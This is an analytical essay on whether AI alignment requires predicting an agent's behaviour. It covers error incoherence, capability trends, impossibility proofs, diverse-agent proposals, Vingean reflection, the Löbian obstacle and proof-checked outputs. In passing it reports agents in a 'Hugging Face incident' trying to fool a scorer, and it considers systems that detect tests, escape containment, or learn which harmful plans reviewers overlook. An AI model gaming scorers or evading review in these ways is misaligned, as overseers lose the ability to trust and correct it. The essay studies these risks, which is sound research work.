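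The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

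Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If our third model averaged nine independent answers, its variance would fall from 9 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 90% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues saw the expected fall in variance when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. Agents can rarely do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

If variance dominates, knowing a system's goal does little to help us predict its failures. If we know that a driver has confused the airport with the harbour, we can predict where his next passenger will end up. But if he gets lost and stops somewhere different each time, we can predict only how often he will fail. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

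However, error-incoherence doesn't measure how often a model fails. A driver who gets lost once in a thousand trips is very predictable, even if he gets lost in a new place each time. RobertM, a LessWrong user, makes a similar objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. He sees no reason to infer that such a model couldn't pursue a harmful goal. He adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones.

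Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, replied that more intelligent systems had less consistent errors in two of its three main comparisons. But those two were the toy experiment and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. The third, which used real language models, had mixed results. The evidence for the effect of task length is stronger, because it appeared in every setting. Sohl-Dickstein also accepted that parts of the team's blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it.

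*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* casts doubt even on the effect of length. On many questions, a long argument can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can, whichever model writes it, so the extra variance might come from the questions rather than the models.

The team conceded in a comment that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured, since the measure compares separate runs of the same task. If ten drivers each set off for a different wrong town, their errors would count as variance, even though every driver has a goal. Someone who knew which town a driver had in mind could still predict where he would arrive. We also can't learn much from separate runs about agents that can coordinate their mistakes, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

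### Trends across models

Forecasters can also extrapolate from one generation of models to the next instead of predicting results on individual tasks. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the recent figures by up to 20%. The long-run growth is roughly exponential and much more regular than the individual results behind it. On a typical task at its time horizon, a model is by definition as likely to fail as to succeed.

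Even when a trend is regular, the forecast depends on where the forecaster starts the trend. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days starting from 2024, but about 196 days starting from 2019. A year of growth from 320 minutes leads to about 92 hours at the faster rate and about 19 hours at the slower one. METR can't yet tell which forecast is better, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, as it warned in May 2026. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models it has measured, is "at least 16 hours".

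Recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute. Benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness in real work, so the same experts may be less wrong about how useful AI will be.

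## Whether alignment requires predicting the agent

A forecaster can extrapolate a benchmark trend without knowing whether the next model will do what its designers intend. Some writers argue that nobody will be able to know this about a system much smarter than people, and that alignment may therefore be impossible. Written out, the argument is:

1. To align a system, people have to predict some feature of its behaviour.
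2. The more intelligent a system is, the harder it is to predict.
3. So alignment gets harder as systems become more intelligent, and may at some point become impossible.

In an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that aligning an agent requires predicting its behaviour. They start from a target set, the set of outcomes a designer would accept. It might include every outcome in which humanity survives, or only those in which the system never lies to its operators. Knowing that a system is safe, in the designer's chosen sense, means knowing that its behaviour will lead to outcomes in the set. They conclude that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment.

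They accept that nobody has to predict every output, since a system whose every output we could predict would be of little use. So the first premise is about outcomes, or about general properties such as "never lies", and it is close to being true by definition. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, an essay that makes a similar case, calls it a conceptual truth. Strictly, the premise is about *knowing* that a system is aligned, because a system might happen to pursue what its designers intend. The essay doesn't count such luck as a solution.

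The second premise must then also be about outcomes or general properties, but the best-known arguments for it, such as Yampolskiy's proof, are about exact actions. As Deep Blue improved, its moves became harder to foresee, but it became easier to predict that it would win, which was what its designers wanted.

### Is it enough to know the goal?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether we can rely on knowing a system's goal, instead of predicting its actions, depends on what a goal is. If a goal is only a summary of what a system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits like carrots because they tend to eat them, they think the appeal to goals is circular. If the system picks up its goal in training, we may misread it. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may really have learned to like red ground, and may start painting the floor once it has red paint. They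 agree that writing the goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but they call the idea a technological fantasy.

The charge of circularity seems too quick. We learn what rabbits like from meals we have seen and use that to predict meals we haven't. This is ordinary induction, though it can go wrong. The robot is a harder case, much like the email agent whose goal might be to answer customers or only to empty the inbox. It shows that finding out a system's goal is hard, but not that it is as hard as predicting every action, or that it gets harder as the system gets smarter.

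Knowing an agent's goal may also not be enough to predict what it will do. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* quotes the commentator Fareed Zakaria on the Hugging Face incident. He points out that OpenAI had trained its agents to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful, all qualities people normally want. He adds that a goal and guardrails didn't make their behaviour predictable. To foresee the attack, someone would also have had to know what the agents believed about the scorer.

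For some purposes we don't need to know the agent's goal. A zookeeper can be sure that a tiger in a sound cage won't eat the visitors, even if he has no idea where it will lie down next. Predicting that certain outcomes won't happen is enough for this kind of safety, and the keeper can do it by knowing how strong cages and tigers are, without the tiger being aligned. Containment helps less with an AI system that we want to act in the world, because it can't do its work while fully contained. A clever enough system may also find a way out that we haven't thought of.

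### Can an agent foresee its own decisions?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a more ambitious argument for the second premise:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it has deliberated.
2. If some fairly simple method could predict whether a very intelligent system will stay within the target set, the system could run that method on itself.
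3. It would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the first step. So there is no such method.

They do not prove the first step, but find it intuitive that nobody can know the outcome of weighing reasons without doing the weighing. They accept that a scientist with a detailed brain scan might work out whether a diner will choose pasta or ratatouille, but expect the calculation to be much more demanding than the diner's own deliberation.

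The first step is false for some general properties. The diner may not know which dish he will choose, but if the restaurant serves no meat, he can know before he opens the menu that he will order a vegetarian dinner. A chess program that chooses from a list of legal moves will make a legal move however long it searches. Even given a proof of this, it would still have to work out which move to make. A safety method that checked the list of options wouldn't shorten the deliberation, so the argument doesn't rule it out.

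Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument is only about certainty, since people can be fairly confident, without thinking about it, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They still doubt that probabilistic predictions will be good enough, partly because nobody has a reliable way to put a margin of error on them. They also cite the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the theorem to mean that whatever controls a system must have the same structure as the system, so we would need to predict the controller of a dangerous AI just as much as the AI itself.

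The theorem shows something weaker, roughly that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. It allows one response to cover many different states. A thermostat can keep a room near 20°C by detecting only whether the air is too cold, without representing the windows, the weather or the people in the room.

They also discuss an argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, who used the halting problem to show that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will harm people. They accept that engineers can still build particular programs that are reliable, such as calculators, but claim that, strictly speaking, nobody can show a system to be safe if it can run every possible program. A programmable pocket calculator with unlimited memory would be a counterexample. It could run any program, but it would never telephone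 anyone, because it has no means of doing so.

One reader objected that "unsafe" follows from "unpredictable" only if nearly all possible superintelligences are dangerous, which nobody has proved. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid this objection by calling a system potentially dangerous whenever we don't know it to be safe. Another reader gave up on guarantees long ago and thought most people in the field had too.

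Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think their argument is a reason to consider a catastrophe more likely, even though it doesn't prove that one will happen. The argument should raise the risk estimate of someone who had overlooked how hard it is to find out what a trained system's goals are. But AI safety researchers have worked on this problem for years under the name "inner alignment", and anyone who has already taken that difficulty into account shouldn't count it again as a problem of prediction.

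### Do more capable systems need more exact goals?

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* doesn't depend on certainty. It uses the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. For the best possible agent,

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

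Here $V(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from situation $s$ onwards, $P$ is its model of what each action $a$ leads to, $R$ is the reward for each step, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. The essay argues that $V$ gets harder to predict as agents get smarter, because $V$ depends on the agent's model and smarter agents have better models. It concludes that we cannot predict $V$ exactly for an agent sufficiently smarter than us.

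However, the essay treats the agent's goal and its value function $V$ as nearly the same. In chess they are very different. $V$ measures how good each position is, and strong programs estimate this much better than we do. The goal is in $R$, which gives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and it is no more complicated for Deep Blue than for a beginner. The essay gives better reasons to expect that goals will become harder to discover. Developers now train models in several stages, and a smart enough system may detect the tests that people use to study it.

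Its most interesting claim is that the more capable a system is, the more accurately we need to predict its goals. The claim relies on a 2021 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who showed that, under certain assumptions, an agent that optimizes a fixed goal far enough makes people worse off if the goal leaves out some of what they care about.

An error in an agent's goal can be harmless when the agent is weak and disastrous when it is strong. Suppose a village has 100 units of water a day, of which its wheat gets 20 and its well gets 80. The villagers' welfare is $\ln w + \ln v$, where $w$ is the water for the wheat and $v$ the water for the well. They put an agent in charge that cares only about the wheat. If the agent can divert up to 30 units from the well to the wheat, it makes the villagers better off, because an even split is best for them. If it can divert 60, they are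 no better off than when they started. As the amount it can divert approaches 80, they are left with almost nothing to drink, and their welfare falls without limit.

But the goal doesn't have to become more and more exact. Suppose the agent instead maximises

$$(1-k)\ln w + k \ln v,$$

where $k$ is the weight it gives to the well. Once it controls all the water, it sends $100k$ units to the well. The ideal weight is 0.5, but with any weight from 0.2 to 0.8 the villagers end up at least as well off as they were at the start, and making the agent cleverer doesn't change this. The disaster came from leaving the well out altogether. Real goals may be less forgiving, and designers may find it hard to list everything that matters to people.

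The villagers could also keep the power to correct the agent as it works. As the essay says, this only replaces one prediction of the right goal with several, but several rough predictions may be much easier to make than one exact one. If the villagers can stop the agent when the well runs low, their most important prediction is that the agent will let them.

### Safer AI and completely safe AI

Yampolskiy concludes that the AI control problem has no solution, and that even the safest AI people can build will be "ultimately not 100 percent safe", as Berlinski quotes him in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?* He considers this insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. He still doesn't want researchers to give up, because he thinks they can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, but nobody has shown that safety increases in proportion to effort.

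Yampolskiy's conclusion doesn't follow from unpredictability alone. A program that plays noughts and crosses by picking squares at random is unpredictable but harmless, and a time bomb is dangerous even when we can predict to the second when it will go off. The conclusion also requires that the system can do great harm, and that nothing we can find out about it rules that harm out.

If "100 percent safe" means that nothing could possibly go wrong, no technology meets the standard. OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* notes that nobody has explicit guarantees for banking software or the software in cars. It also mentions an engineer whose team reviewed the Apollo programme's code and found subtle bugs that had done no harm because the code containing them had never run. Aviation regulators typically accept a risk of catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems of up to about one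 in a billion per flight hour. OpEdNews replies that a bug in the Apollo code might have killed a few astronauts, while an AI system could bring ruin on the whole world. This is a good reason to demand a much lower probability of failure, but not a probability of zero.

How low the probability of a catastrophe has to be depends on how long the danger lasts. If it is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the yearly probability starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of never having one is about 98%. So imperfect safety can be enough if it improves quickly. We can't infer from Yampolskiy's proof about predicting actions whether safety will improve that quickly.

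### Wolfram on defining alignment

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, Wolfram said that alignment has no mathematical definition, and that any set of constraints we put on an AI will have consequences we didn't expect. This is a problem for anyone who starts from a target set, because somebody has to say what is in the set before predicting whether an agent will stay within it, and people disagree about what they want.

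We can still define some of what we want, such as a program that never sends money without its owner's password. A constraint can also work even when it has consequences we didn't expect. For centuries, the rules of chess have led to positions that surprised players, but they have never allowed a bishop to move from a light square to a dark one.

Wolfram's point also counts against pessimists who say alignment is mathematically impossible. If alignment has no mathematical definition, they have to choose one before they can prove that.

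### Zenil's impossibility proof

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, claim to have such a proof. The senior author is Hector Zenil of King's College London, and *PNAS Nexus* published a shorter version in April 2026. Their main argument goes like this:

1. An AI system with general intelligence must be computationally universal.
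2. By the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the formal framework of such a system contains true statements that nobody can prove within it. When the system meets one, it has to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, and this may lead to unpredictable outcomes.
3. Any further system that people add to constrain it is incomplete in the same way.
4. So no finite hierarchy of controls can guarantee that the system is fully predictable or aligned.

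The second step doesn't establish much. A program that can't prove a statement can print "don't know" and carry on. If it uses a rule of thumb instead, that rule is part of the program and may be regular. The paper's example of a framework that is predictable but too weak for general intelligence is Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can decide every statement in it, but in the worst cases the running time grows at least doubly exponentially with the length of the statement, so even this example can be infeasible to predict in practice.

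They also give a proof from the halting problem. They imagine an agent that simulates a Turing machine, and whose outputs settle down if the machine halts and keep changing otherwise. Anyone who could always tell whether such an agent will settle down could solve the halting problem. This is correct, but they extend the result to "any LLM AI agent", and we can easily tell that an agent built to answer "hello" to everything will settle down. They also say that the proof makes steering an AI impossible, but it only covers whether an agent's outputs settle down, not whether the agent does what people want. An agent could settle down to giving the same harmful advice every time, and a helpful agent may never stop varying its answers.

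### Relying on many different agents

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think full alignment is impossible and propose "agentic neurodivergence" instead. People would keep many AI agents with different goals so that none could dominate, and would side with the agents most aligned with human interests. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* compares this to a natural ecosystem.

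They claim that the probability of all $n$ agents adopting harmful behaviour at once falls exponentially with $n$, assuming the agents have "orthogonal" objectives. If each of ten agents independently turned harmful with probability 0.1, the probability that all of them did would be $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. But different objectives don't make agents independent. The agents may share training data, or need the same resources for different purposes. If there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes every agent harmful, adding agents will never bring the probability below 1%.

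If a single harmful agent can do irreparable damage, the relevant probability may instead be the chance that at least one of the ten turns harmful. That chance is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, and it rises as we add agents. The proposal works only if the other agents can stop a harmful one in time.

AI systems could still align with one another against people, although Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that the impossibility proof also rules this out. Agents can converge even though no algorithm can always tell whether they will, just as many programs halt although the halting problem is undecidable.

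In their experiment, language models debated ten ethical questions, such as whether to allow euthanasia for any kind of suffering and how to stop the exploitation of the Earth's resources. In one group, a human expert tried to provoke proprietary models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok-2. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to provoke the rest. Each debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes. The researchers analysed 1,029 comments in all.

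The open models' comments fell into more than 12 clusters of meaning, compared with at most five for the proprietary models. The open models also seemed to change their opinions more often, usually under the influence of the two provocateurs. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, take this as evidence that diversity makes a group of AI systems more resilient, though they acknowledge that the open models need more governance.

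The cause of the difference is hard to determine because the groups contained different models, and one had a single human provocateur while the other had two AI provocateurs. Small models such as TinyLlama, which has only 1.1 billion parameters, may also produce varied comments because they lose track of the conversation.

The measure of opinion change is doubtful as well. It combines changes in a comment's meaning (40%), complexity (30%) and emotional tone (30%), so a model could lower its score by restating an opinion more gloomily and at greater length. A score counts as low if it is below

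$$\text{median} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{75th percentile} - \text{25th percentile})$$

for that topic, with the threshold kept between 0.3 and 0.7. If the scores are spread evenly around the median, this is simply the 25th percentile. About a quarter of the comments would then have low scores however steady the debate was, unless one of the limits came into play.

The researchers attributed a change of opinion to a provocateur if it met any of several criteria, one of which was a score above 0.6 for closeness in time and meaning. In a debate of 50 comments, a comment straight after a provocateur's gets about 0.4 for timing alone. A similarity in meaning of about 0.4 out of 1 is then enough to pass the threshold, and two comments on the same question could easily be that similar. With two provocateurs, more comments come straight after one of theirs, so we should expect this method to find more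 influence among the open models even if the provocateurs persuaded nobody.

A debate of 50 comments can't test a theorem about what happens in unlimited time. It also doesn't test whether diverse agents can restrain a harmful one, because the models only exchanged comments. Researchers could give agents control of a shared resource, have one of them try to seize it, and measure how often the others stop it as their number and variety grow. If the provocateurs did change the other models' minds, that is worrying for the proposal, because a harmful agent might win over the agents that are supposed to restrain it. People would also have to find out which agents are most aligned with human interests before they could side with them.

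## Approving an agent whose actions cannot be foreseen

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't have listed its moves in advance, but they had reason enough to enter it in a match because they knew it searched for winning moves. A self-improving AI system would have to reason similarly about a smarter version of itself before switching it on. Researchers call this Vingean reflection. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviews early attempts to formalize it mathematically.

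The usual model of a rational agent doesn't help, because it ignores the limits on what the agent can calculate. An agent in that model picks the option with the highest expected utility, and to calculate the utility of building a successor, it would have to calculate what the successor will do. The report therefore concentrates on agents that use formal proofs. According to its abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but proof seemed to be the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

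### Proving that whatever it does will be acceptable

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that build successors like themselves, which build further successors, and so on. They called these tiling agents, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Each agent has to approve the next without knowing its actions, so the actions can appear in its reasoning only inside quantifiers, as Arbital puts it. The agent can prove that whatever its successor does in any situation will be acceptable, without identifying the specific actions.

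Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that nobody fully trusts, called the suggester. The suggester can propose any action, but it must attach a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A simple verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback action if it isn't. As long as everything the agent can prove is true, it does at least as well in expectation as it would by taking the fallback, however strange the suggestions are.

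Now suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design. The main thing to prove is

$$\forall o:\quad EU(o, \pi(o)) \;\geq\; EU(o, f(o)),$$

where $o$ is anything the successor might observe, $\pi(o)$ is the action it will then take, $f(o)$ is its fallback action and $EU$ is expected utility. The proof has two cases. If the successor falls back, the two sides are equal. If it doesn't, it must have found a proof that its action is at least as good as the fallback, so the action *is* at least as good.

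(The agent also has to show that the new fallback is no worse than the old one. It must allow for the chance that something damages the successor, so that it stops acting on its observations at all.)

### The Löbian obstacle

The second case moves from "the successor has a proof" to "so it is true". If we write $\Box\varphi$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi$", the agent needs to prove

$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

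for every claim $\varphi$ that its successor might rely on. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove this only for claims that it can already prove.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that $T$ has no proof of $\varphi$. This is equivalent to proving that the new axiom doesn't contradict $T$, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. So $T$ contradicts "$\varphi$ is false", which means $T$ proves $\varphi$.

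An agent that could trust all its successor's proofs in this way could therefore prove that every action, even a terrible one, is at least as good as the fallback. An agent that uses only standard axioms avoids this mistake but can't approve even an obviously safe successor that uses the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It doesn't stop people from approving the first agent, because we can simply believe the axioms are true.

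Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what goes wrong when an agent trusts its successors too much. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next successor will either press the button or have proved that somebody will press it later. Either way the button would get pressed, so the agent decides to wait. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. With standard axioms, the agent can't complete this argument, so it presses the button.

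### Partial solutions and their costs

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let $T_0$ be the standard axioms of set theory, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus "whatever $T_0$ proves is true", and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, but after seven replacements the latest agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve another in the same way. Starting from $T_{1000}$ would only postpone the problem, and each successor would still be able to prove less than the one before.

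Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems, each of which can trust the next, so the sequence of agents never has to end. However, the trust covers only claims that some checkable condition, such as "up to time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world", holds at every time $t$. It does not cover claims such as "somebody will eventually press the button". An agent can still use the method to compare total rewards if later rewards count for less and less.

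Replacing proofs with probabilities avoids Löb's theorem but does not necessarily stop an agent from putting off pressing the button. A probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues allows almost the same procrastination.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) offer what they call mathematical sketches of results on when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to modify itself. This is easy to show for an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one big calculation, provided that only its behaviour affects its rewards. But such an agent has already foreseen all its later choices, so this isn't really Vingean reflection.

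An agent that makes each choice separately may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets \$10 for pressing green twice, \$5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that its other choice is red, the expected payoff is \$3.50 for pressing red and only \$3 for pressing green, so it may press red both times. It would have done better to modify itself beforehand so that it always pressed green.

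Demski and colleagues must assume that such problems don't arise. Their most realistic theorem also allows each self-modification to change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent needn't know which action it will choose later, but it must estimate that action's value as accurately as if it did. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned research note, finds that small errors in these estimates carry over to the conclusion without growing. The errors would still have to shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

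### Calibrated belief about long computations

To estimate the value of a choice it hasn't made, an agent has to guess the result of a calculation it hasn't done. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such guesses. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ as an example. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic any statement implies every truth of arithmetic. In probability theory, a claim can't be less probable than something that implies it. So a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

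Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The prices change daily while a slow process proves theorems. Roughly, the reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

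Suppose that on day $n$ the market price is 50 cents for a share that pays \$1 if the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7. A trader could sell one share every day. If about one digit in ten is a 7, she pays out an average of 10 cents a share and keeps 40, so she makes about \$400 from the first thousand shares, and her profit grows without limit. A logical inductor's prices rule out unlimited profit of this kind, so its price has to settle near 10 cents unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

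In the same way, if a program's outputs always stay within a certain range, a logical inductor learns to expect this, often long before it could compute the outputs themselves. We'd like to have this kind of belief about an agent whose computations are too long to repeat.

A simpler market might pay out only when somebody proves the sentence. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that such a market's prices would measure whether a sentence is provable. If neither a sentence nor its negation had a proof, shares in both would be worthless. In logical induction, by contrast, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

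The guarantee holds only in the long run because the definition rules out only unlimited profits. If the market overcharges for a thousand days and then corrects itself, the trader keeps her \$400 and the market still qualifies. It would also qualify if the correction took a billion days. So we can't use the definition alone to decide whether to trust the reasoner's opinion of a particular successor tomorrow. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and call it "ultimately impractical".

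Demski and colleagues think logical induction is the right place to start, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. This is a problem for an agent that tries to follow the plan it would have committed to at the start. They list further conditions that they conjecture would fix this, but they haven't yet proved a tiling theorem for such an agent.

### Choosing a program together with a proof

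By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide for every program whether it has a given nontrivial property of behaviour. A designer can avoid this limit by building a program along with a proof that it has the property she needs. She doesn't have to predict the rest of its behaviour.

Suppose a neural network controls the heater in an egg incubator, and nobody understands the network. We can pass its output $u$ through one extra line of code:

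$$\text{power} = \min(100, \max(0, u)).$$

The heater gets between 0 and 100 watts, whatever number the network produces. The proof treats $u$ as a variable, so it still holds if someone replaces the network with a much more capable one.

We care more about the temperature than the power, and for that we need a model of the incubator. Say that each minute its temperature changes from $x$ to

$$x' = 0.9x + 0.1r + 0.02p,$$

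where $r$ is the room's temperature in °C and $p$ is the power in watts. If the incubator is at 40°C or below and the room at 20°C or below, then $x'$ is at most $36 + 2 + 2 = 40$. So an incubator that starts at or below 40°C will stay there.

The proof is correct, but the eggs could still die. If the room reaches 30°C in a heatwave, constant full power will bring the incubator to 50°C. Somebody might also cover it with a blanket, making it lose heat more slowly than in the model. The specification is also incomplete, because a network that never turns the heater on satisfies it and lets the eggs go cold.

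A search process can find a gap in a model that the model's designers didn't know was there. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used tracks on the circuit board as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. It couldn't have found this solution in a simulation with only the features that seemed relevant, but a proof about such a simulation wouldn't have covered the real board.

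Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies guarantees by construction to programs that modify themselves. An untrusted proposer, such as a language model, suggests a change together with a proof that the change obeys a fixed policy. A small trusted "gate" admits the change only if the proof is valid. Her example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the policy requires each change to extend what the interpreter does without altering the results it already gives. The gate admits a rule that makes "(2 3 4)" mean 2 × 3 × 4, since "(+ 1 2)" still gives 3, but rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

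This works on a real computer, with proofs in the language Lean. The guarantee holds after any number of changes, because each one preserves the old results. But the policy doesn't ensure that the new behaviour is good. A rule that made "(2 3 4)" mean 2 + 3 + 4 would preserve the old results equally well.

Amin's gates can be changed, but only through another gate one level up, and people still have to trust the program that checks the proofs. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling agents, suggested that designers might accept a fixed top level like this, which could make it easier to show that an AI system will have the properties they want. The Löbian obstacle matters most if the system must also be able to replace the checker.

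### Checking outputs instead of predicting them

We may not need to know anything about how an agent works if we can check what it produces. A computer may take only minutes to check a proof that took an agent years to find, because it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The check doesn't depend on understanding the proof's overall strategy or on how persuasive the agent is.

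On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. That is about one family for every eleven problems, and presumably nobody could have predicted which problems the model would solve. Scientific American, as cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Mathematicians can check the proofs without the prompts, which OpenAI didn't publish.

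According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the manuscripts' main results have a proof in Lean, which a computer can check. The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Readers depend on experts to check the results without a Lean proof, some of which OpenAI has said could be wrong. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts may need months or years to review a major claim.

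OpenAI had released solutions to a smaller set of ten problems in August, each of which had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs of all ten contained no instances of "sorry", the keyword that marks an unproved step.

Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the manuscript. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0 for convenience, so it is provable in Lean that some number $x$ satisfies $1/x = 0$, although in ordinary mathematics no number does. Someone who understands both statements has to compare them, but this is much less work than following the proof, because the statement may be a few lines long and the proof thousands.

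### Why plans are harder to check than proofs

Suppose an agent proposes to reduce malaria in a district by draining a marsh. Whether this will work depends on whether the mosquitoes breed in the marsh or in the water tanks behind the houses, and whether the villagers' wells will run dry afterwards. The written plan can't settle these questions, so the reviewer has to supply facts about the world, whereas someone checking a proof needs only the axioms, the rules and the text. A strongly uncontainable agent may rely on a fact that the reviewer has never heard of.

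She also has no complete statement of what the plan should achieve. People want less malaria, but they also want water, fish and a quiet life, and probably nobody has written down how much of each they would give up. If she makes the wrong decision, she may not be able to restore the marsh, whereas OpenAI could withdraw three manuscripts.

Human review is also more likely to fail as an agent submits more harmful plans. If a reviewer has a 99% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, and an agent submits 69, she has about a 50% chance of approving at least one. An agent that learns what she overlooks will need fewer attempts. By contrast, a proof checker without bugs rejects every invalid proof, however many the agent submits. An agent may also attack the check itself, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do when they looked for ways to fool a scorer.

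Parts of a plan can be as easy to check as a proof. A computer can confirm that a railway timetable, however it was made, never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once, but it can't confirm that the drivers will turn up.

### What each approach needs to know

| Approach | What someone must know in advance | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about how the agent decides | Its goal, its way of choosing, and why its proofs or estimates deserve trust | Which actions it will choose |
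| Building in one property | The property, the code that enforces it and, for effects on the world, a model of the surroundings | Everything else it does, including whether it is useful |
| Checking each output | What counts as a good output, and that nothing gets past the check | How it finds its outputs, and whether it will find any good ones |

We would learn the most from the first approach, since it might justify trusting an agent in situations nobody has listed, but it is also the furthest from practical use. The 2025 results depend on assumptions that no real system is known to meet, and they take the agent's goal as given, whereas the designers of a trained model have to infer it. Amin's gate and the Lean checks already run on ordinary computers, but they work because somebody could state exactly what to prove.

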